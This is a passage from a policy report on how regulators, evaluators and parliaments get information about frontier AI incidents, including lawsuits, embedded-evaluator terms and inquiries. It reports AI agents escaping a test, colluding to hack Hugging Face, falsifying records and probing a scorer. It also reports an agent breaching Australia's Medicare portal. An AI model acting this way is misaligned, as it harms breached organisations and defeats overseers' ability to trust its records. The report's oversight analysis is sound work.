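In all three states, the attorney general must bring a civil lawsuit to obtain penalties for false statements or missing reports. The lawsuit normally becomes public on filing, and the complaint names the company and describes the alleged breach. The public would therefore usually learn more at that stage than when the Commission opens proceedings under the AI Act, because the Commission need not announce them.

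The public might still not see the earlier stages of enforcement. None of the laws requires an attorney general to announce an investigation or explain a decision not to sue. If Halvorsen privately agreed to correct a misleading report, outsiders might notice the new version without learning that the state had asked for the correction.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Companies can also go to court to challenge a duty to publish, as Elon Musk's company xAI is doing over AB 2013, an earlier California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI available in California to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). An illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require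 a searchable list of works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and later asked the court to block the law while the case continued. It makes three constitutional claims. The first is that the law takes its property without compensation, because information about its datasets is a trade secret that loses its value once competitors can read it. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI as saying the law gives competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models. The second claim is that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The third is that the law is too vague.

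California answers that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in giving the public transparency, according to Weld's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that large technology companies control what people can find out about these systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their summaries by January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI. This suggests a developer can comply without ruining its business, though it doesn't prove that xAI's datasets contain no secrets.

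On 4 March 2026, district court judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. He limited his finding on the property claim to the complaint "as pled", so xAI could still make a more detailed case.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its May brief. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that they cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI found no published ruling as of 28 November.

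### What the case means for safety findings

The property claim would be harder to make against SB 53 and similar laws, because they let a company redact its trade secrets, and a bad test result is unlikely to count as one.

Redaction does not resolve the forced-speech claim, because a company can object to having to write the report at all. That objection may be stronger for safety reports than for training data, because an assessment of catastrophic risk includes judgements on which experts disagree, while the source of a dataset is a fact. A developer could lose the argument over AB 2013 and still claim that SB 53 forces it to express an opinion. California could reply that SB 53 lets each developer set its own risk thresholds and report its own conclusions, so no developer has to repeat the state's view.

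A Ninth Circuit victory for California would help defend other disclosure laws, but it would not settle whether they are valid, because the appeal concerns only whether to block AB 2013 while the case continues. xAI also brought its property and speech claims "as applied" to itself, so the ruling would depend heavily on xAI's own circumstances. If xAI won on its speech claim, other developers would have a reason to challenge the duty to publish risk assessments.

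A regulator that published its own findings would avoid much of this problem. If California tested Tern and announced the 9% failure rate, Halvorsen would not have to say anything. Halvorsen could still object if the announcement revealed a trade secret it had been required to hand over, but the failure rate alone probably would not reveal one. The three states' frontier AI laws currently give them no power to test a model, so they could announce such a result only if a company gave it to them.

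## The Hugging Face investigation: what outside evaluators may publish

A state that cannot test a model itself may have to rely on private evaluators, who can work inside a company only on terms the company accepts. Those terms cover what the evaluators may see and publish. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is an example.

That July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

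### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the groups' assessment would inform its technical report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

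*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, answers seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and added the question of whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective.

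Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern became more important in November, when California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", an allegation that the August report cannot help anyone judge.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. During that visit and a second one in early August, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together held about 1,300 transcripts. If the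 investigators had stopped after two days, they would have seen less than a quarter of these, all selected for signs of the break-in.

The final data still had gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, although only in small experiments. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. They also had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves.

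They also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its work and warned that they might not have noticed if its analysis had been deliberately misleading. Readers need to know this to judge how far to trust the findings, and the investigators deserve credit for disclosing it.

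### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general terms. It could redact any other non-public information. The report identifies several redactions, for which OpenAI cited intellectual property:

- **The agents' reasoning.** The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so the authors paraphrased some of the others and marked them with curly brackets.
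- **The main model's history.** OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved.
- **Smaller details.** These include some figures related to the size of the data and part of one agent's name.

The first page states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the authors' conclusions. This is much better than silent cuts, but it depends on the authors' judgment of what is important. In an earlier study of several companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that it had lost some interesting supporting details without mentioning each loss.

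OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the authors made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of these changes may have improved the report, but readers cannot tell, because edits of this kind, unlike redactions, are not visible in the published text.

In a footnote, the authors explain that METR depends on good relationships with companies. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI, and this suggests that the effect had limits. But the footnote shows that evaluators who need a company's permission may write with future invitations in mind.

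### What OpenAI's own report added

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. At 37 pages, it was shorter than the 91-page outside report but covered a longer period and more subjects. OpenAI disclosed that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also admitted missing several warning signs and revealed that the agents had entered other organisations' systems. The investigators' remit covered none of this, so some of the most damaging facts came from OpenAI.

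OpenAI's most reassuring claims fell outside the investigation. OpenAI wrote that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, and it set out plans to improve security, monitoring and incident response. The investigators thought OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they had no mandate to test this. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job.

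The outside report concentrates on how and why the agents cooperated. It describes agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task, and concludes that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. It also gives an outsider's account, which OpenAI could not supply itself, of what the company provided, what it held back and how far the evidence could be trusted.

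### The argument over embedded evaluators

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page document is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work, so it leaves open who decides what to publish.

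In a public letter that month, evaluators set their own minimum conditions, including independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Evaluators also argued in an open letter that they should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's first choice, Accenture's AI business Faculty, would struggle to meet that condition because Anthropic, which is paying for the work, already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

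On 13 October Reuters reported that the companies had sought more control than their promises implied. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had asked for strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take what they learned to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract with language the companies already use, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

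Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, at least for new evaluators.

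Two days later, Anthropic announced a deal with METR and a three-tier system for outside evaluators (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and need no approval, though Anthropic can still redact. METR is in the top tier. Six of its staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

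OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary widely, even within one company.

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluators can reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether it removed anything important to their conclusions |
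| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic, October | Potentially the whole report, since SecureBio needs approval to publish | Not reported |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Narrowly defined passages | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the content |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
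| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions limit its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a report under Transluce's editorial control, but the pilot's terms ban publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, so Transluce could not have published results about it under these terms.

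Apollo's terms also limit its use of information from employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

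Critics said the access fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators too. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce's announcement confirms that OpenAI vets Transluce's team. Screening people who will handle secrets is reasonable, as long as the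 company cannot use the screening to exclude its critics.

OpenAI's employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October the company dismissed three of them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, a worried employee might now wait for permission before telling an evaluator where to look.

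By the start of December, the companies had published many of their terms, but the new arrangements had yet to be tested publicly. Transluce's six weeks were due to begin early that month, so its report was unlikely to appear before mid-January. OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, but METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and a study that found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. These publications resemble METR's work from before October and do not show what would happen if a company and an embedded evaluator disagreed about a redaction.

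### When a secret explains a risk

The hardest disputes will concern information that is both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk, such as how OpenAI trained its research model. A competitor might pay a lot for that information, but anyone assessing whether OpenAI's next product could behave the same way needs to know whether OpenAI trained it the same way. The legal definition of a trade secret does not settle these disputes, because information can meet every condition in the definition and still explain why a model is dangerous.

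Suppose an evaluator finds that Tern falsified its logs because of a new training method that Halvorsen invented and plans to use again. The evaluator wants to describe the method, and Halvorsen wants to remove the whole passage. There are three obvious ways to decide.

| Who decides | Candour | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen | It can show the evaluator almost everything, but the evaluator may soften the report to avoid a fight | Quick if Halvorsen wants to publish; otherwise it can stall | Low, unless the evaluator can say what is missing |
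| The evaluator, after hearing Halvorsen's comments | The report can be blunter, but Halvorsen may show the evaluator less | Quick, if Halvorsen has a deadline for comments | Higher, though readers may suspect that the evaluator wants to be invited back |
| A third party, for disputed passages only | Halvorsen risks less by sharing a secret, and the evaluator has less need to bargain | Slower, unless the third party has a deadline too | Highest, if it depends on neither side |

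If the company decides what to publish, delay can be a bigger problem than redaction. Under a framework that OpenAI introduced in September, its senior safety staff decide which reports of misbehaviour need further investigation. When OpenAI launched the framework, it disclosed six incidents for the first time, including one from almost a year earlier, in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

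Under Anthropic's tiers, METR has both the widest access and some of the strongest publication rights, presumably because Anthropic has worked with it before. Companies might instead be expected to show less to evaluators who can publish freely. The arrangement is encouraging for established evaluators, but a new one has to start with less access and ask for approval, which could make it cautious while it is trying to earn better terms.

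None of these arrangements clearly provides for a neutral party to settle disputes. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee may well be fair, but it belongs to the organisation being assessed, and Transluce mentions no deadline for its ruling.

The best rule would probably combine the second and third rows of the table. The evaluator would control the conclusions. Halvorsen could ask the evaluator to remove specific secrets, with reasons, and a third party would rule only if they disagreed. The rest of the report would appear on time. In Tern's case, the third party could remove the recipe but keep the statement that the falsified logs resulted from a training method Halvorsen plans to use again. That would warn the public without helping a rival much.

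The third party would need technical expertise and secure facilities, and it might favour secrecy because nobody can take back a published secret. A regulator could take on this role itself. The European Commission already has a procedure for rejecting confidentiality claims once it has opened proceedings, but the procedure doesn't cover the information requests it sent after the incidents.

A regulator that relies on an evaluator's report should not settle for the public version. It should require:

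- the full report, without redactions, which OpenAI's committee will get from Transluce
- the draft that the company commented on, together with its comments, so that officials can see changes in emphasis and tone
- a list of the access the evaluators requested, what the company refused and who selected the data
- a public note on each redaction, giving the reason and explaining whether a conclusion depends on the missing material.

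Those notes should also cover evidence that never entered the report, since readers can't detect its absence by looking for redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

The regulator should also treat every question outside the agreed scope as unanswered. The August report, for example, is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Above all, the regulator could make outside investigations compulsory after serious incidents. Evaluators would then have less reason to fear that a blunt report would stop companies from inviting evaluators in. A company could still look for a more lenient evaluator next time, so the regulator would need a say in who is chosen.

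## The Australian inquiry into OpenAI: how parliaments obtain answers

A parliament can question both the company behind an incident and the officials who dealt with it. Australia's parliament did so in late 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. OpenAI apologised at a public hearing, but much of the detail emerged seven weeks later, when the government released its emails and text messages.

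### From the breach to the announcement

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says the agent did not access any personal health records.

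The dates below come mainly from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the released documents. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent broke into the portal | Nobody |
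| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the breach while reviewing its agents' past runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | Nobody new, because the email went unnoticed that day |
| 11 September | Services Australia found the email in a daily check | Its cybersecurity team |
| 14–15 September | The team investigated and confirmed the vulnerability | The agency's technology executives |
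| About 19 September | The news reached the centre of government | The Prime Minister's office, national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | The public |

OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Australia what it had found. It emailed a public inbox, and Services Australia then took nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. Those nine days are hard to blame on OpenAI, although phoning a minister would have been quicker.

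A short delay before the public announcement was reasonable. In an email that ABC News later obtained, OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to make the server run commands without a password. Anyone who read that before Services Australia had fixed the flaw could have looked for it. But the documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They may have been thinking about security, how the news would look, or both.

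### What OpenAI told the committee

Parliament already had a committee that could investigate. Both houses set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, when OpenAI knew about the breach but the government did not. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the opposition proposed the committee and the government agreed to support it. Its remit covered 13 areas, including national security, productivity and copyright. Written submissions closed on 14 September, so the public had no chance to raise the breach in them.

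Days after Albanese's announcement, the committee called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports. Sam Altman declined, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a public hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where he began with an apology.

The committee asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers as soon as it discovered the breach. Kwon replied that staff had treated it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that this was a mistake. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his account of what had changed since:

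- OpenAI would tell an affected organisation about a breach straight away, even if it did not yet fully understand what had happened.
- It now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm if one used the internet in a way it should not.
- It had told the New South Wales government about another breach the previous week within 48 hours.

Kwon also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches and would support mandatory incident reporting.

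Some of these answers are easy to check. The New South Wales government knows when OpenAI contacted it, and the released emails confirm that the first warning about Medicare went to a public inbox. But the committee had no obvious way to test whether the new alarm worked. It had the same difficulty with Anthropic's evidence. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, said it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach in Australia. The committee's twelve members could not repeat a search that large, and would need someone with access to Anthropic's records to do it.

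In *The Guardian* the next day, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, called it disappointing that the members had not asked Kwon "a few harder questions". When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes the exchange as awkward. It was the committee's job to ask Walsh for questions, though Duniam had a point, since an expert's questions are more useful before a hearing than after it.

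Darcie Newland, who works on policy for the Working with Women Alliance, made a different complaint in The Point's *AI Select Committee*. She argued that members had let companies advertise at the hearing and had not asked about harms AI already causes, such as sexualised images made from ordinary photographs. Her criticism partly reflects her own field, but a committee with 13 subjects and a few days of hearings will miss some questions, and a recent incident in the news is likely to take up much of the time.

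### What the government's documents added

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at Senator Fatima Payman's request. The documents recorded the government's response far more precisely than Kwon could have described it. He could explain when OpenAI sent its email, but not why nobody in the Prime Minister's office knew about it for nine days.

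The documents came too late for the October hearings and only a week before the committee's report was due. If members had received them by 6 October, they could have compared Kwon's account with the emails while he was in the room. A committee investigating an AI regulator should therefore ask for the regulator's correspondence with the company before it calls either to testify.

Officials may cite commercial confidentiality to withhold such correspondence. Under a 2003 Australian Senate order, Senate committees must not accept this reason unless a minister makes the claim and explains its basis, including any commercial harm that disclosure might cause. The order does not automatically apply to a joint committee such as the AI inquiry, but it is a good model for one because it would stop officials from withholding a file from members just by marking it confidential.

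### The committee's independence and its findings

The committee sent Albanese its early advice in an open letter on 12 October, six days after Kwon's appearance. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

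David Pocock, an independent senator, said that the Prime Minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw a copy on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that Pocock feared the committee's work was serving "a political purpose". Jo Briskey, the committee's chair, from the governing Labor party, and Duniam, from the opposition, both insisted that the committee was working independently.

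The markings show that the adviser reviewed the recommendations, but not that the committee changed any of them. The review was still unwise, because the committee might have wanted to criticise the government's slow handling of OpenAI's email, and an adviser to the Prime Minister should not see that criticism first. A committee overseeing an AI regulator would face the same problem whenever its chair and the regulator's minister belonged to the same party.

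On 10 November the government announced that it would introduce mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies and a new regulator to enforce them. The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, later made 46 recommendations, which are summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Four of these recommendations directly concern how parliament and the public would learn about future incidents.

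The first is a set of clear deadlines for reporting incidents. OpenAI waited four weeks because it had no duty to report sooner, or at least none it recognised. Kwon told the hearing that a framework would set "clear expectations".

The second is independent evaluation by people with "employee-like access" to a company's systems, who could check claims such as Kwon's about the alarm. The committee suggests that companies training their models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, which would avoid repeating the same tests in every country. But Australia might then depend on bodies such as Britain's AISI, which cannot order a company to provide a model and is not accountable to Australian voters.

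The third proposal would limit how regulators can use incident reports. If the law required Halvorsen to report that Tern had broken into a hospital's computers, the regulator could not use that report to impose a penalty. It could still fine Halvorsen based on evidence it gathered independently, such as the hospital's own records. This should make companies more willing to report honestly. It would not require secrecy, because the protection would apply even if the public knew about the incident.

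The fourth is a standing parliamentary committee on AI. A select committee normally ends when it delivers its report, so this one will not be able to ask Kwon what OpenAI found in its review of tests since November 2025. A permanent committee could call him back, and its members would have time to learn the subject.

None of these recommendations changes the law by itself. Pocock also wrote a dissenting report, in which he argued that AI companies should have to seek permission before using copyright material.

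### Letters and subpoenas in the United States

Australia's hearing depended partly on OpenAI's wish to repair its reputation. Members of the US Congress have had more trouble getting answers about the Hugging Face break-in. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents, but the majority party largely controls that power, so other members have to rely on voluntary answers.

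The first requests to OpenAI came by letter from members of the US House. In early August, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the senior Republican and Democrat on a cybersecurity subcommittee, asked for a briefing, as MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026) reports. Other members, including the Democrat Greg Casar, asked for internal records of the incident by 24 August.

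OpenAI's reply on 31 August described how its staff respond to alerts, including a rule that they pause an agent if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI had already published much of this. According to The Next Web (2026), it did not send the logs, but Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) says it provided some of them. Either way, the members did not get everything they wanted. Casar objected that letting hand-picked investigators in for six days was no substitute for public release.

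On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. One question asked for every incident since OpenAI was founded in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. METR and Redwood Research could not have answered it, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern.

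Mother Jones dismissed the investigation as a "mild concession" to public anger. This may be too harsh, because Hawley belonged to the majority and was better placed than Casar to seek a subpoena. But he had little time. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his successor may not pursue the same questions.

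The change is already affecting other investigations. In November, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who is due to chair the Senate's main investigative subcommittee, wrote to technology companies about their donations to President Trump's White House ballroom. He warned that they could face subpoenas in January unless they handed over documents voluntarily. Major companies had ignored investigators' requests or withheld documents over the previous two years, according to The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*. Such requests will be much harder to ignore once Blumenthal's party controls the committee.

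New York City Council had mixed results with its subpoena power when it invited AI companies to a hearing on 5 October. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI stayed away even after the council issued a subpoena.

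Those who came testified under oath, but Menin was still frustrated because none of the four companies present would give a numerical estimate of the risk of a catastrophe. They may have been avoiding the question or may not have known the answer. A subpoena cannot produce an estimate that nobody has made, so questions about specific events and documents, such as "When did you first record this incident?", are likely to get more useful replies.

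### The European Parliament's weaker powers

The European Parliament cannot subpoena a company, but its members can put written questions to the Commission. Piotr Müller obtained the AI Office's staff numbers this way. A member could also ask how many models the AI Office has evaluated or how many requests for information it has sent, and neither answer would identify a company. However, the Commission can reply vaguely, and the member has few ways to get a better answer.

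Parliamentary committees can invite companies to hearings, but Anthropic showed how easily a company can refuse when it declined to meet members about Mythos.

For a more serious problem, a quarter of the members can request a committee of inquiry under Article 226 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It investigates alleged breaches or maladministration in the application of EU law, though not while the same facts are before a court. In 2022 the Parliament set one up on Pegasus, spyware that governments had used against journalists and politicians. Representatives of NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, came to answer questions, but the Polish government refused to meet the committee when it visited Warsaw. An inquiry into the AI Office would probably get more cooperation, since the Commission has to work with the Parliament on every new law.

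Members can sometimes read confidential documents too. During the talks on TTIP, a proposed trade agreement with the United States, they could read the negotiating texts in secure rooms but could not take copies away. The Parliament could ask for a similar arrangement for AI evaluations. Members could then check whether the Commission's public account of a case matched the file, which a journalist cannot do without winning a transparency request. If they thought the Commission was hiding too much, they could also go to the Ombudsman, although the dispute over X's risk report showed that the Ombudsman's findings do not bind the Commission.

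### What closed hearings can and cannot do

British MPs, like their Australian counterparts, questioned AI companies in public in October, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. But some evidence is too dangerous to discuss in public. If a committee had asked Services Australia about the Medicare portal on 14 September, when the portal had an unfixed flaw, officials could have described the flaw safely only in private.

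Closed hearings also let members test a regulator's account. Suppose an AI regulator announced that Halvorsen had improved Tern's safeguards, but did not publish the 9% failure rate. In private, members could ask for that figure and the new one, whether the same specialists had repeated the test, and whether Halvorsen had known the requests in advance. If the regulator had just accepted Halvorsen's word, these questions would probably reveal it.

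But members have to know which questions to ask, and most are not engineers. When a hearing is public, an expert such as Walsh can notice a poor answer and write about it the next day, but nobody outside the room can correct a mistake made in a private hearing. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it cut off the office's funding in 1995. A national testing institute could advise a committee instead, unless the committee was examining the institute's own work.

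Which members take part also matters. In December 2026 congressional investigators interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how its advanced chips had reached China. The House Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman left his committee out of the interviews. Jim Himes, a Democrat on the committee, argued that its intelligence briefings made it especially well placed to question Huang. Himes had a political interest in saying so, but a chairman who excludes well-informed colleagues from a private session can weaken the questioning without the public noticing.

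Anyone who holds a document can also leak it, and in the United States a legislator can sometimes release it lawfully. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected his conduct at the hearing. The Australian case involved less sensitive material, but OpenAI's email and the marked-up letter both reached journalists. A company might reasonably refuse to give a committee Tern's weights, but it would have a weaker reason to withhold the failure rate, because a leak of that figure would mostly cause embarrassment.

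The harder problem is that members who keep the secret cannot explain their conclusions to voters. If a committee hears damaging evidence and then announces that it is satisfied, voters have to trust it a great deal. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, partly addresses this by publishing reports with asterisks in place of sensitive text. Readers can at least see that something is missing and read the rest of the argument.

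Australian committees can also decide later to publish evidence they heard in private. A committee could tell Halvorsen at the start of a closed hearing that it will publish the transcript once the company has fixed the flaw and had a chance to identify any genuine trade secrets.

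## Medicines regulators: publishing trial data and refusal letters

Parliaments usually obtain a company's documents after something has gone wrong. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the European Union, routinely receives such documents and publishes many of them. Companies run or pay for most of the trials it assesses, so it depends heavily on them for evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long kept secret its reasons for refusing drugs, but began publishing them in batches in 2025.

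### How EMA came to publish trial reports

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU sends EMA a clinical study report on each trial. The report describes how the company ran the trial, how well the medicine worked and what side effects patients had. EMA used to treat these reports as confidential. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, a Danish group that reviews medical evidence, asked for reports on two anti-obesity drugs. EMA refused, citing the companies' commercial interests, and the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman.

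The Ombudsman closed the case on 24 November 2010, and six days later EMA adopted a policy for releasing documents on request. According to Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU*, EMA has since said that it does not consider trial data commercially confidential. The Ombudsman had no more power over EMA than over the Commission in the case of X's risk report, but EMA still changed its approach.

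In October 2014 EMA's management board adopted Policy 0070, under which the agency publishes trial reports without waiting for a request. The first reports appeared in October 2016. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) gives several reasons for the policy, including public trust in the agency's decisions, fewer duplicate trials and the chance for outsiders to reanalyse the evidence. In the first year, more than 3,600 users downloaded over 80,000 documents. These figures show demand for the reports, but they don't show whether anyone found a mistake or prescribed a medicine differently.

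### What EMA publishes, and when

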